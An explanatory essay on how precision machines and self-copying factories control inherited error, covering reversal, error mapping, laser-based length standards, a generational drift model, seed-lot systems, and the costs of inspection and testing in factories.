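A reversal separates the error of a part from the error of the instrument that measures it. Suppose a spirit level on a machine bed reads 12 micrometres per metre. Either the bed slopes or the level is wrong. The operator turns the level end for end and reads it again. The slope now has the opposite effect on the reading, but the level's own error is unchanged:

first reading = slope + level's error

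second reading = −slope + level's error.

If the first reading is 12 and the second is −4, half their sum gives the level's error, 4, and half their difference gives the slope, 8.

An operator can check a square by reversing it against a hanging steel blade with two parallel edges. The operator adjusts the blade until the square fits against one edge, then turns the square round and tries it against the other. It fits again if it is true; otherwise it leaves a gap whose angle is twice the square's error.

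Reversals work for many other measurements. The American Society for Precision Engineering has offered a tutorial on such methods for flatness, squareness, straightness, level, angles and length scales. Most of the methods need only simple algebra and trigonometry. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys ways to measure a part accurately without an object that someone else has calibrated.

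Reversal cancels an error only if the error stays the same between readings. If the level's reading also varies randomly by 1 micrometre per metre, the calculated slope is uncertain by about 0.7 micrometres per metre. Repeating the test a hundred times would reduce this to 0.07, provided nothing warmed up or shifted in the meantime.

### Mapping a machine's errors

For most of the history of machine tools, a machine with a crooked slide made crooked parts until someone scraped the slide straight. With error mapping, the builder can leave the slide crooked, measure how it moves, and have a computer correct each movement.

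A slide meant to move in a straight line can go wrong in six ways. It can travel the wrong distance, stray up or down, stray sideways, or rotate about any of three axes. A machine with three slides has 18 such errors, plus three for the angles between the slides. Each varies with position, so the error map is a large table of corrections.

The idea dates from the 1960s, and the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) applied it in the 1970s to a measuring machine, the Moore M5Z. According to NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology*, NBS chose the M5Z because nearly all of its errors were the same every time, so a computer could correct them. The machine was already very accurate, and its horizontal movements were repeatable to about 25 nanometres, roughly a hundred atoms side by side. Its vertical movements were somewhat less repeatable. Less accurate machines had more room for improvement,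 but on most of them much of the error was random and could not be corrected this way.

The M5Z's lead screws were among the best in the world, but the machine's repeatability was much better than their accuracy. NBS kept the screws to move the machine and added lasers to measure how far it had moved. The team then measured the errors at points 5 cm apart throughout the machine's range. Later work showed that most machines move almost as rigid bodies, so measuring the errors along a few lines is enough.

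Error mapping corrects a machine's repeatable error but leaves its random error and any error in the map. If a machine has a repeatable error of 5 micrometres and a random error of 0.5, a good map makes it about ten times as accurate. If the random error is also 5 micrometres, the total error falls only from about 7 micrometres to 5. A measuring machine can reduce its random error by averaging many readings, but a cutting machine usually can't, because it cannot put back metal it has removed.

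This is why designers care so much about repeatability. *Design for Precision*, a 1998 review by Schellekens, Rosielle and colleagues, found that precision engineers give it top priority. The review defines repeatability as how closely results agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility as how closely they agree when conditions change. A map needs both, since one made in a cool workshop in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The M5Z's motors drew current and gave off heat even when they stood still, so NBS ran temperature-controlled water past them to keep them at 20 °C.

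Mapping lets a machine build one more accurate than itself. Suppose a grinder with slides that curve by 10 micrometres makes the slides of a second grinder, which curve by at least as much. If the second grinder repeats its movements to 0.5 micrometres, and someone maps it with instruments that are also accurate to 0.5 micrometres, the second grinder can position its tool to about 0.7 micrometres, making it about 14 times as accurate as its unmapped parent. The curve in the parent's slides has almost no effect on the result, so g for this kind of error is close to zero. But a map cannot correct poor repeatability, so the parent can still make its offspring permanently less accurate, for example by leaving a bearing surface so rough that the slide sticks and jumps.

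The map is a computer file, so a factory could copy it perfectly, but the copy would be useless in the next machine. Each machine has its own mixture of inherited and new errors, which someone has to measure afresh.

NIST says that mapping made accurate measuring machines cheaper because designers no longer needed both near-perfect repeatability and near-perfect geometry. Nearly all such machines now use it.

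### Who checks the gauge

Scraping, closure and reversal give shapes and angles, but not sizes. Comparing three plates can show that a surface is flat, but not that a bar is one metre long. For some purposes this does not matter. Halsey points out that a steam-engine shaft needs to be round, straight and a good fit in its bearings, but that a ten-inch shaft can be several thousandths of an inch off. If a line of machines made every part 0.1% larger in each generation, the parts of each new machine would still fit one another. But a new part might not fit an old machine or a bearing bought from elsewhere.

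Sizes therefore need a reference standard. A workshop checks its gauges against a master gauge, a calibration laboratory checks the master against a better one, and the laboratory's own standards go to a national institute. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, as each generation of copying does. If four comparisons each add 50 nanometres independently, the workshop gauge is uncertain by 100 nanometres. But the chain does not get longer over time. Next year the workshop's gauge will still be four steps from the national standard, whereas a gauge copied from this year's would be five steps away.

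Until 1960 the chain ended in a metal bar. The bar had defined the metre since 1889, so no higher standard could have revealed a change in its length. *Historical perspective*, from BIPM, the international bureau that still keeps the bar, describes how the definition changed first to the wavelength of light from krypton atoms and then, in 1983, to the distance light travels in a given time. The speed of light is now exactly 299,792,458 metres per second by definition, and the second is defined by a frequency of the caesium atom. Neither the speed of light nor this frequency can wear out, and all caesium-133 atoms are identical.

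Laboratories measure machine parts with an interferometer because timing a light pulse is impractical when light crosses a metre in about 3 billionths of a second. The interferometer splits a laser beam in two, sends one half to a fixed mirror and the other to a moving one, and recombines them. The combined light goes from bright to dark and back each time the moving mirror travels half a wavelength. For a red helium-neon laser that is 316 nanometres, so a metre is about 3.16 million cycles. Electronics count the cycles, which turns most of a continuous measurement into a whole number.

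BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019; the BIPM website now lists a 2026 edition) describes this as a primary method, one that needs no reference standard of the same quantity. A laboratory can therefore obtain a length from just a frequency and a count. For very small distances, it can instead use X-rays to count layers of atoms in silicon, much as it uses laser light to count half-wavelengths. The layers have a known spacing of about 0.192 nanometres.

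So the chain of gauges checking other gauges ends, and it need not pass through a national institute. *Certification, self-calibration and uncertainty in optical surface testing* (Evans and Davies, 2013) contrasts the usual chain of comparisons with realizing the metre locally. Even a cheap laser may be good enough. In 2007 CIPM, the international committee for weights and measures, recommended a wavelength of 632.9908 nanometres for unstabilized, uncalibrated red helium-neon lasers, with an uncertainty of 1.5 parts per million. That is 1.5 micrometres over a metre, or 15 nanometres over a centimetre.

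If a self-copying factory made its own lasers, small errors in their construction would hardly change the wavelength, because neon atoms determine it. Each laser would have to operate on the right one of neon's several wavelengths, but that is a discrete choice, much like choosing the right DNA letter. The reference standard would not be inherited from earlier factories, even though the factory had built the instrument that used it.

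Temperature errors are harder to avoid. Air slows light slightly, and a laser measurement that ignores this is off by 0.27 mm per metre. Instruments correct for it using the air's temperature and pressure, but a 1 °C error in the temperature still shifts the result by about 0.9 micrometres per metre, and a 1,000-pascal error in the pressure, about 1% of an atmosphere, shifts it by 2.7 micrometres per metre. Steel parts are more sensitive to temperature, expanding by about 11 micrometres per metre for each degree, so a factory with a perfect laser and a thermometer that is one degree off would make most large steel parts the wrong size. The factory therefore needs reference standards for its thermometers and pressure gauges too.

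### How accurate machine tools have become

Maudslay called his bench micrometer the Lord Chancellor, after England's highest judge, because it was used to settle disputes. It could show a difference of a thousandth of an inch, about 25 micrometres. Some 170 years later, the M5Z repeated its movements to a thousandth of that distance. This corresponds to a halving about every 17 years, although the smallest difference an instrument can show is not quite the same as repeatability.

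| Machine | Approximate figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Maudslay's micrometer, early 1800s | 25 micrometres | smallest difference shown |
| Industrial robots today | around 10 micrometres | positioning |
| Machine tools today | a few micrometres | finished parts |
| Machine tools today | under 1 micrometre | positioning |
| M5Z measuring machine, 1970s | 0.025 micrometres | repeatability |
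| Machines for printing computer chips, 1998 | a few thousandths of a micrometre | positioning |

The figures for robots and current machine tools come from Kakinuma, who also reports that special machines with non-contact drives and bearings can now cut parts to nanometre precision. In 1998, Schellekens and colleagues reproduced a well-known graph by the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi forecasting the improvement in machining accuracy, and judged that it had predicted the trend well.

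This record shows that the copying principle does not hold across generations of machines. Machine tools have made machine tools since Maudslay's day, and if each had been less accurate than the machine that made it, the best modern lathe would be less accurate than his. The principle fairly describes a single cut on an uncorrected machine, because the part then has the machine's errors plus errors from bending and heat.

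Kakinuma's explanation of why machine tools are more accurate than robots shows where the principle needs changing. A modern machine tool measures the position of its moving table directly, as well as the rotation of the motor, and keeps adjusting until the table is in the right place. Its positioning then depends more on the measuring scale than on the screw that drives the table. It would be better to say that a part is no more accurate than the machine plus all the measurements used to correct it. Those measurements can come from a laser or a closed circle, so they need not get worse from one generation to the next.

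The historical trend is weaker evidence about a factory that runs without people, because it depended partly on skilled workers who scraped the plates, chose the best screws and decided when a result looked wrong. Halsey thought that no other shop work demanded better judgement. Better materials and designs also contributed to the trend. But many of the checks do not require precise positioning. A robot that positions things to within 10 micrometres could check a square by reversing it against a gauge that detects a tenth of a micrometre, because the gauge makes the measurement and the robot only has to put the square within the gauge's range. The robot would have to repeat such checks as the machines wore, at intervals that depend on how fast they drift.

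## How many generations can pass before recalibration

No line of self-copying machine tools has run long enough for anyone to measure its drift. A simple model with illustrative figures can still show what determines how many generations can pass before recalibration.

Take one dimension that each machine passes on to the next, such as the straightness of a slide. Let W be the furthest it can deviate from the specification in either direction. Each copy reproduces a fraction g of its parent's deviation, where g is the gain in Orgel's rule, and adds a new error. Part of the new error, the bias b, is the same every time. The rest is random, with a standard deviation of d:

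next deviation = g × present deviation + b + random error.

If the founder is perfect, copying is pure (g = 1) and the only new error is a bias b of 1 micrometre per generation, the deviation grows by 1 micrometre each generation. It reaches a tolerance W of 10 micrometres after W/b = 10 generations.

Random errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation after n generations is only d√n. Suppose that three standard deviations must fit within the tolerance, which leaves about one chance in 370 of a misfit. The limit is then

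n = (W/3d)²,

or about 11 generations when d is 1 micrometre. Halving the random error raises this to 44, whereas halving the bias only raises the earlier limit from 10 to 20.

A real machine has both kinds of error. With b and d both at 1 micrometre, the bias uses up 4 micrometres of the tolerance after four generations and the random error uses up the other 6, so the limit is four generations. The table shows how it changes with g.

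| Gain g | Bias only | Random error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | 5 |
| 0.95 | 13 | no limit | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Correcting a tenth of the inherited deviation in each generation adds only one generation to the limit when both errors are present, but correcting a fifth removes the limit, meaning that the chance of a misfit stays at or below one in 370 in every generation. A gain above 1 does less harm than one might expect, because the deviation exceeds the tolerance before the errors have had much time to multiply.

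A machine also has many critical dimensions, all of which must fit. If 100 dimensions drift independently and each has a one in 370 chance of being out of tolerance, nearly a quarter of the machines have at least one misfit. With random error only and g = 1, keeping the whole machine's risk of a misfit at one in 370 cuts the limit from 11 generations to seven for 10 critical dimensions, five for 100 and four for 1,000. The limit from bias depends only on the worst dimension, so one dimension with a bias of 2.5 micrometres limits the machine to four generations, however good the others are.

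### Copying by eye

*An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation* (Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, 2012) tested the pure-copying version of this model with 200 volunteers in 20 chains of ten. Each volunteer saw the previous person's picture of a prehistoric handaxe on an iPad and resized a second picture to match it. The copying errors had a standard deviation of about 3.4% of the axe's size. The model predicts that errors of this size produce a spread of about 11% after ten copies, and the chains drifted apart at about the predicted rate.

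When the second picture started out larger than the target, people also tended to stop shrinking it too soon, and the average size grew by more than chance would explain. When it started out smaller, the average did not shift significantly. Grinding and milling approach the final size from above, so a machine that stopped cutting as soon as a part seemed to fit could have a similar bias.

Kempe and colleagues then compared their result with 2,601 real handaxes, made over 1.2 million years. The lengths of these axes have a standard deviation of 30% of the average. Pure copying by eye would have produced more variation than that in fewer than 200 generations, or about 4,000 years. The need for an axe to fit the hand may have limited the variation by acting as a reference standard outside the line of copies. In the drift model, a gain of about 0.993 holds the spread at 30% indefinitely, so each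 maker would have had to correct less than 1% of the inherited deviation. Alternatively, toolmakers may never have tried to copy size exactly.

### Wear, heat and inherited drift

A machine's accuracy also changes while it works. In *Derivation of a cost model to aid management of CNC machine tool accuracy maintenance*, Shagluf, Longstaff and Fletcher (2015) attribute this to bedding in, wear and collisions. In *A Sensor-Based Method for Diagnostics of Machine Tool Linear Axes*, Vogl, Weiss and Donmez (2015) add pitting, corrosion, cracks and backlash, which is looseness between moving parts. The damage varies along a slide, so a machine can be accurate at one end of its travel and inaccurate at the other.

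Heat acts faster than wear and can account for 40% to 70% of the geometric error in finished parts (Gao, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2023, *Machine tool calibration*). A change of one degree alters the length of a metre of steel by more than the whole tolerance in the example. The machine mostly recovers its shape when it cools, but the parts it cut while warm stay wrong. Heat adds to the bias b if the workshop warms up in the same way every day, and to the random error d if the temperature varies unpredictably.

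Robots also drift. In *Monitoring, Diagnostics, and Prognostics for Robot Tool Center Accuracy Degradation*, Qiao and Weiss attribute robots' declining reliability to age and wear. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998) includes a standard test for drift in the position and orientation of the robot's hand. Some changes may appear within a working day. *Supervised Machine-Learning Methodology for Industrial Robot Positional Health Using Artificial Neural Networks* describes a way to check a robot's joints for lost accuracy after two hours of continuous running.

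Wear can also reach the next generation. Call the time in which every machine makes one copy a round, and suppose that a slide wears by w each round. If a parent passes on its worn shape at full size, then after T rounds a machine that is k generations from the founder deviates by

wT + bk.

The wear term is the same for every machine because each new machine starts with the wear its parent had at the time of copying. With w at 0.25 micrometres and b at 1, the founder is off by 2 micrometres after eight rounds, and its one descendant in the eighth generation is off by 10. Replacing old machines with new ones would remove only wear that does not affect the parts a machine makes, such as a worn seal.

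Factories have no agreed interval for recalibrating machine tools. Shagluf and colleagues call the choice subjective. Some factories calibrate once a year, partly for the paperwork, but it is more common to wait until the finished parts become less consistent. Waiting is riskier with self-copying machines, because an inaccurate one might build several successors before an inspector notices anything wrong.

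The interval between calibrations can also be adjusted over time. *Adaptive decision support for suggesting a machine tool maintenance strategy* (Shagluf, Parkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes software that schedules more calibrations when a machine's accuracy is declining and replaces some calibrations with quick checks when it is stable. GSO's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2025), which adopts an international document, gives laboratories methods for setting and revising intervals.

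Vogl and colleagues propose a box of motion sensors that stays on the machine and measures how its slides have changed. Five runs along each of three slides would take about 15 minutes. In simulations, the box measured straightness to within about 4 micrometres. The uncertainty should be no more than a quarter of the tolerance, so this is good enough for an ordinary machining centre, for which the international standard allows a straightness error of 20 micrometres. It is not good enough for the 10-micrometre tolerance in the drift model, which would require an uncertainty of 2.5 micrometres or less.

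The recalibration schedule depends on whether wear or inherited drift reaches its limit first. Suppose wear requires calibration once a year and inherited drift requires it every four generations. If a machine takes a year to build its successor, roughly the doubling time that Forethought estimates for fully automated robot factories, the fourth generation arrives after four years. Annual calibration would have corrected the drift several times by then, so wear sets the schedule. If building a successor takes a month, the fourth generation arrives after four months and inherited drift sets the schedule. The two intervals are equal when a copy takes three months. At present speeds, a self-copying industry would probably recalibrate its machines because of wear, but inherited drift would matter more as copying became faster.

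Recalibrating a machine does not correct the machines it has already built, so the best time to calibrate a new machine is before it starts building. A factory that can tolerate four generations of drift could calibrate only the new machines that are four generations from their last calibrated ancestor, and count each as a new founder. In a steadily doubling population, that would be one new machine in four.

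### How many generations an industry needs

A million-fold expansion takes about 20 doublings. If every machine makes one copy per round and keeps working, the average machine at the end is ten generations from the founder. Only one machine is 20 generations away, which is less than half the 45 generations Kowald's probes took to fail.

Even if the machines averaged ten generations from the founder, 41% of them would be further away than that, so a limit of ten would not be enough. But machines that reach the limit could do other work and leave the copying to machines closer to the founder. The table shows how many rounds it would then take to get from one machine to a million without recalibration.

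| Generations allowed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 10 or 11 | 21 |
| 7 | 27 |
| 5 | 43 |
| 4 | 71 |

A limit of ten generations delays the expansion by only one round. With a limit of four, the expansion takes more than three times as long, because most machines soon reach the limit and the population stops doubling. If both bias and random error used up the tolerance within four generations, an industry could not grow quickly without recalibrating. An industry that managed ten generations could put off recalibrating until it was a million times larger.

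An industry can also limit the number of generations by reserving its best machines for the critical parts. Suppose these parts take a hundredth of the work of building a machine, so that a machine that makes nothing else can supply them for 100 new machines per round. The founder makes the critical parts for the first hundred or so machines. Some of those machines make them for roughly the next 10,000, and some of those make them for the rest. The critical parts are then at most three generations from the founder's, although the population still doubles every round. Other parts may have passed through as many as 20 generations of machines, so this works only if their tolerances are loose.

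### Vaccine seed lots and certified crops

Vaccine makers already limit the number of generations in this way. A live vaccine contains a weakened virus, which can mutate each time the maker grows a new batch from an old one, a step called a passage. The danger became clear soon after the yellow fever vaccine, strain 17D, was introduced in the 1930s. *17DD and 17D-213/77 Yellow Fever Substrains Trigger a Balanced Cytokine Profile* reports that between 1938 and 1941, after varying numbers of passages, some versions produced only weak immunity and others were more harmful to the nervous system.

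The solution was the seed lot system, introduced in 1942 according to that paper and in 1945 according to *The Present and Future of Yellow Fever Vaccines* (Hansen and Barrett, 2021). The maker grows one large lot of virus, tests it thoroughly and stores it as the master seed. The maker then grows working seeds from the master seed, and vaccine from the working seeds. Each new batch of vaccine starts from the stored seed instead of from the previous batch.

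The result is a very wide and shallow family tree. Manufacturers have distributed about a billion doses in 80 years, which would take 30 doublings from a single dose. Yet Hansen and Barrett report that the seeds for the three versions now in use stay within narrow ranges, at passages 234 to 238, 237 to 238 and 285 to 286. (The virus copies itself many times within each passage, so these numbers count batches and not generations of virus.)

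A seed lot eventually runs out. *Molecular and phenotypic analysis of a working seed lot* describes one used to make the 17DD yellow fever vaccine in Brazil, which lasted 17 years and produced many millions of doses. No other lot at the same passage was left, so the makers used a large batch of vaccine as the new seed and compared it with the old one in monkeys. The new seed was one passage further from the original virus. If every lot lasted as long, ten passages would be enough for 170 years.

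World Health Organization guidelines extend the system to other biological products made from microbes or cells, to prevent genetic drift. They set no universal limit, so each product has its own maximum number of generations between the stored seed and the finished product. This maximum must be consistent with the documents that support the product's licence. In practice, it probably reflects how far the maker has tested the product, which may be well short of the point where drift would do harm. The builders of a self-copying factory could likewise set their limit at the number of generations they had tested, such as five.

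In the United States, Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists four classes of certified crop seed: Breeder, Foundation, Registered and Certified. A variety can normally go through no more than two generations beyond Foundation seed, or fewer if the breeder says so. If each plant yields 50 usable seeds, two generations multiply the Foundation seed 2,500-fold. Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations of generations for certified seed* allows two exceptions with the breeder's permission. Growers can recertify Certified seed if nobody is maintaining the higher classes. They can also grow one extra generation for a year if a certifying agency declares a shortage, but they can't recertify seed from that generation.

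The rule does not limit the total number of generations from the original plants. *General Standards Section 6* from CCIA, California's seed certifier, allows Foundation seed to descend from earlier Foundation seed. The purity of Foundation seed depends on how carefully the breeder maintains it, just as the accuracy of surface plate copies depends on someone checking the originals.

The drift model leaves out selection. In a culture of living cells, a mutant that grows faster than its neighbours can take over in five to ten passages. ISSCR's *Genomic Characterization*, a standard for stem cell research, advises against using cells more than ten passages after thawing them from a tested bank. Self-copying machines would face a similar danger if a fault made them copy themselves faster, for example by causing them to skip an inspection.

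### Parts that snap into place

Designers can also stop some errors from accumulating by changing the parts. A child can build a straight wall from plastic bricks without placing any of them precisely, because the studs guide a slightly misplaced brick into the right position as the child presses it down. Each brick's final position depends almost entirely on the shape of the bricks.

Such a joint has a capture range, the largest misplacement it can correct, and a seating error, the small uncertainty left once the part is in place. Within the capture range, the gain for placement errors is close to zero. The robot arm described earlier doubled its error in each generation. Suppose it instead snaps the link into a socket with a capture range of 1 mm and a seating error of 0.01 mm. A parent whose hand is off by 0.8 mm then places the link as accurately as one whose hand is off by 0.1 mm. The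 seating error makes the hand miss by only 0.02 mm in the child and in every later generation.

A part placed outside the capture range jams or snaps into the wrong socket. This is a discrete error, like a wrong DNA letter, but it is usually easier to find. A brick in the wrong position is off by a whole stud, so a crude sensor can detect it and the machine can try again. Designers can therefore let the assembling robot work to a loose tolerance, as long as its errors stay well inside the capture range.

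Snapping does not correct the size of the parts. A row of 100 blocks that are each 5 micrometres too long is 0.5 mm too long. If the errors are instead random, with a standard deviation of 5 micrometres, the row is typically off by only 0.05 mm. A factory that moulds its own blocks can let its assembly robots drift, but its moulds have the same problem as the slide in the drift model. If each mould is a copy of the last, a bias of 1 micrometre per copy makes the blocks 10 micrometres too long after ten generations, and they may stop fitting blocks from older moulds. The factory still has to measure its moulds against a reference standard, although it will probably have far fewer moulds than robots.

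## What inspection, rejection and calibration cost in factories

Measuring moulds, slides and gauges takes time and equipment, and replacing those that fail takes more. Ordinary factories already have these costs, so their figures give a rough estimate of the costs for a self-copying factory.

### Inspectors, instruments and machine time

About 602,000 people in the United States worked as quality control inspectors in 2025, and 64% of them, or about 385,000, were in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*. The bureau's *Producing the goods of the future* (2026) puts total manufacturing employment at just over 12.8 million in 2024, so about 3% of manufacturing workers are inspectors. This leaves out some inspectors who work in factories but count under another industry because an agency employs them. Including all 602,000 would raise the share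 to only 4.7%.

The share varies by industry. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* and a separate bureau table for machine shops, which also covers makers of screws, nuts and bolts.

| Industry, May 2023 | Inspectors as a share of workers |
|---|---|
| Foundries | 5.7% |
| Plastic products | 5.2% |
| Motor vehicle parts | 4.3% |
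| Machine shops | 4.2% |
| Aircraft and spacecraft parts | 4.1% |

More accurate products do not seem to need a larger share of inspectors. Aircraft parts have to be far more accurate than most plastic goods, yet plastics makers have proportionally more inspectors, perhaps because moulding takes so little labour. The figures cover only people whose main job is inspection, so they leave out the time machinists spend measuring parts between cuts. Machine shops have about five machinists for every inspector. If machinists spent a tenth of their time measuring, inspection and measuring together would take over 6% of the labour in machine shops.

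Machine shops employed only 60 calibration technicians among 340,520 workers, so most shops probably hire outside firms or leave the job to other staff. Calibration also takes machine time. The sensor check that Vogl and colleagues proposed takes about 15 minutes. Running it daily would use about 1% of the time on a machine that operates around the clock, and two days a year for a full calibration would use another 0.5%.

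Chip factories spend much more on checking. Yole Group's *+15% in 2025* reports that sales of measurement and inspection equipment passed $18 billion in 2025. That was about 14% of spending on wafer-fab equipment, the machines that build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. That figure excludes machines that test finished chips. A forecast by the trade association SEMI (2026) implies that sales of these were about $11.7 billion in 2025. Together, the two kinds of equipment account for roughly a fifth of all spending on chipmaking machines. The share is approximate because the two organisations define the market differently. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* puts 2025 wafer-fab equipment sales at $129 billion, compared with SEMI's $116.9 billion.

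Consultants often quote a much larger "cost of quality", typically 15% to 20% of a company's sales. Such estimates usually combine the costs of preventing faults, inspecting products, scrapping or repairing bad ones, and dealing with faults that customers find, but one company may include design reviews and lost customers while another counts little more than scrap. Adding such a figure to the shares above would count inspectors' wages twice.

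Manufacturers rarely publish their scrap and rework rates. An average across industries would not be very informative anyway, because these rates depend heavily on how many steps a product takes to make.

### How yield falls over many steps

Suppose a machine takes 100 steps to build and each step goes right 99% of the time. Only 37% of the machines will have no fault. If the factory tests only finished machines and scraps every faulty one, it has to do 273 steps of work for each good machine.

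The factory could instead build the machine as separate modules, test each module and scrap only the bad ones. The table leaves out faults caused by joining good modules.

| When the factory tests | Steps of work per good machine | Tests per good machine |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 273 | 2.7 |
| Every 25 steps | 129 | 5.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 111 | 11 |
| Every step | 101 | 101 |

Testing four modules eliminates most of the waste. If a test takes as much work as a step, testing every ten steps takes the least work of these options, at 122 units in total. Testing every step takes 202 units, because the extra tests add far more work than they save.

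Factories usually repair an expensive machine instead of scrapping it, but finding a fault early still saves time. An engineer quoted in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) says that a humanoid robot typically contains 40 to 50 motors. If each robot has 45 motors and 1% of motors are faulty, 64% of robots will have no faulty motors. Testing every motor for one minute before assembly takes 45 minutes per robot. If replacing a faulty motor in a finished robot takes four hours, skipping those tests adds an average of 108 minutes of repairs per robot.

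In general, it is worth testing a part early if

cost of the test < chance of a fault × extra cost of finding it later.

In this example, early testing saves time if more than one motor in 240 is faulty, assuming the final test would detect every faulty motor.

Finding a fault late is especially expensive in chipmaking, where a wafer goes through hundreds of steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) estimates that losing a standard box of 25 wafers costs about $544,000 (roughly $21,800 per wafer) for the "3-nanometre" generation of chips, compared with $338,500 (roughly $13,500 per wafer) for the earlier "5-nanometre" generation. These figures appear to reflect the prices customers pay, so they probably overstate what the chipmaker has spent on a wafer that fails partway through. Still, they help explain why, as the article reports, chipmakers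 are adding inspection steps.

### Sampling, false accepts and false rejects

An inspector can check a random sample instead of every part. Suppose a batch of 1,000 parts includes ten faulty ones and the inspector checks 50. There is a 60% chance that all 50 are good. If 100 parts in the batch were faulty, that chance would be less than 1%. Sampling therefore reveals common faults more reliably than rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one part in 1,000, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 parts.

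Sampling works better if the inspector records each part's size instead of only passing or failing it. Suppose a shaft has a tolerance of 10 micrometres either way, and the machine that makes it has random variation with a standard deviation of 2 micrometres. A worn tool now makes the average shaft 4 micrometres too thick. Only one shaft in 740 is out of tolerance, so a pass-or-fail check of four shafts would almost certainly miss the problem. But the average of four measurements has a standard deviation of only 1 micrometre, so a shift of 4 would stand out. The factory could replace the tool while nearly all the shafts were still usable.

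This doesn't work for isolated faults, such as a crack in a single gear. The factory has to inspect every part to find those, and even then the test will pass some bad parts (false accepts) and fail some good ones (false rejects). Suppose a test catches 99% of bad parts and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. In a batch of 1,000 with ten bad parts, it will reject about ten bad parts and ten good ones. If only one part is bad, it will still reject about ten good ones. As production improves, good parts therefore make up a larger share of the rejects. Similarly, most of the letters that a polymerase cuts out are correct.

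A factory can reduce false accepts by inspecting parts to a stricter limit than they need. Suppose a part may deviate by 10 micrometres and production varies with a standard deviation of 4, so that 1.2% of parts are out of tolerance. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 micrometres, the factory can guard against false accepts by passing only parts that measure within 8. It will then reject about 4.6% of parts, nearly three-quarters of them good. A more accurate gauge would allow a looser limit and save most of those good parts.

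### What a tighter tolerance costs

The same machine, with its standard deviation of 4 micrometres, can also supply parts to a much tighter tolerance if an inspector rejects every part outside it.

| Tolerance, either way | Parts within tolerance | Parts made per good part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 micrometres | 99.7% | 1.003 |
| 8 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 38% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 5.1 |

Tightening the tolerance from 12 to 8 micrometres adds about 5% to the number of parts, but by the bottom of the table each halving of the tolerance almost doubles that number. Measuring also becomes harder. If the gauge's uncertainty must be within a quarter of the tolerance, it can be up to 3 micrometres in the first row but only 0.25 in the last.

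At some point it is cheaper to buy a more accurate machine than to keep measuring and recutting parts. In *Exploring mother machines*, Hanson describes how Coldwater Machine, an Ohio company, needed to make parts with features positioned to within about 0.0002 inches, or 5 micrometres. On ordinary machine tools, workers had to make a cut, take the part to a measuring machine, bring it back and cut again, often several times. The company then acquired a jig borer, a machine for making very accurately placed holes. Its manufacturing manager says that this cut processing time by at least 50% to 60%. Greater accuracy can save time by making most of the checks unnecessary, but one company's account doesn't show how common such savings are, and it leaves out the price of the machine.

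Halsey's *Methods of Machine Shop Work* (1914) describes a similar saving in assembly. Under an older system, a worker made one part to size and then adjusted the matching part until the two fitted. Under the newer system, workers made every part to fit a gauge, so that any shaft would fit any bearing without adjustment. Halsey concluded that better workmanship makes a product cheaper up to "a certain (or uncertain) point", because assembly needs less fitting. Beyond that point, further improvement raises the cost quickly.

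For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 parts and each misfit takes half an hour to correct.

| Workmanship | Making the parts | Parts that do not fit | Correcting them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 100 hours | 30% | 150 hours | 250 hours |
| Good | 150 hours | 2% | 10 hours | 160 hours |
| Very fine | 300 hours | almost none | almost 0 hours | 300 hours |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a machine of intermediate precision is the cheapest. A part that doesn't fit delays assembly, much as a wrong base stalls a polymerase, so some extra accuracy saves time in both cases.

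Halsey also warned that gauges, special tools and inspectors are an overhead that a factory cannot easily cut when sales fall. Owners had to scrap much of their gauges and tooling whenever they changed the product, so they tended to put off improvements. A self-copying factory that kept one design for many generations would get a lot of use from each set of gauges, but there would be the same reason to delay a better design.

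### What robot makers report

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reports that more than 80% of its robots pass their final tests at the first attempt, and that this share, called the first-pass yield, is rising every week. First-pass yield is usually lower than the share of robots that eventually work, because the company can repair and retest those that fail. If every attempt had an 80% chance of success, a robot would need 1.25 attempts on average. Figure says it has reached a rate of one robot an hour. At that rate, about five robots a day would need more work if the line ran around the clock.

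The 80% comes after Figure has inspected parts from its suppliers and checked its work at more than 50 points along the production line. Its battery line has a first-pass yield of 99.3%, but a battery pack is much simpler than a whole robot. Each finished robot then goes through more than 80 functional tests, and some of the failures could be false alarms. If each of 80 tests wrongly failed a good robot 0.28% of the time, a fifth of perfect robots would fail at least one. Figure does not report how many of its failures are false alarms.

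Some faults appear only after a machine has been running for a while. To find them, Figure has its robots squat, jog and do shoulder presses for thousands of cycles, a procedure called burn-in. How long burn-in should last depends on how quickly weak parts fail. If weak parts fail at a constant random rate, after ten hours of use on average, a two-hour test will catch 18% of them and a 24-hour test will catch 91%. Figure says that running more robots for longer still revealed failures it had not seen with fewer.

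Chinese manufacturers publish more about their tests than about their yields. Shenzhen Government Online describes a factory in Foshan, built by Leju Robotics and an equipment maker, that is designed to finish a humanoid robot every 30 minutes. Its line has 24 assembly processes, and each robot must pass 77 inspections and 41 tests that simulate working conditions. At a pilot line in Beijing, technicians test each part of a robot for one to three hours after installing the torso and limbs, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots*. The finished robot then has a two-hour endurance test, so testing takes three to five hours even if technicians test all the parts at the same time. Pilot lines exist to find problems, so a mature factory might test for less time.

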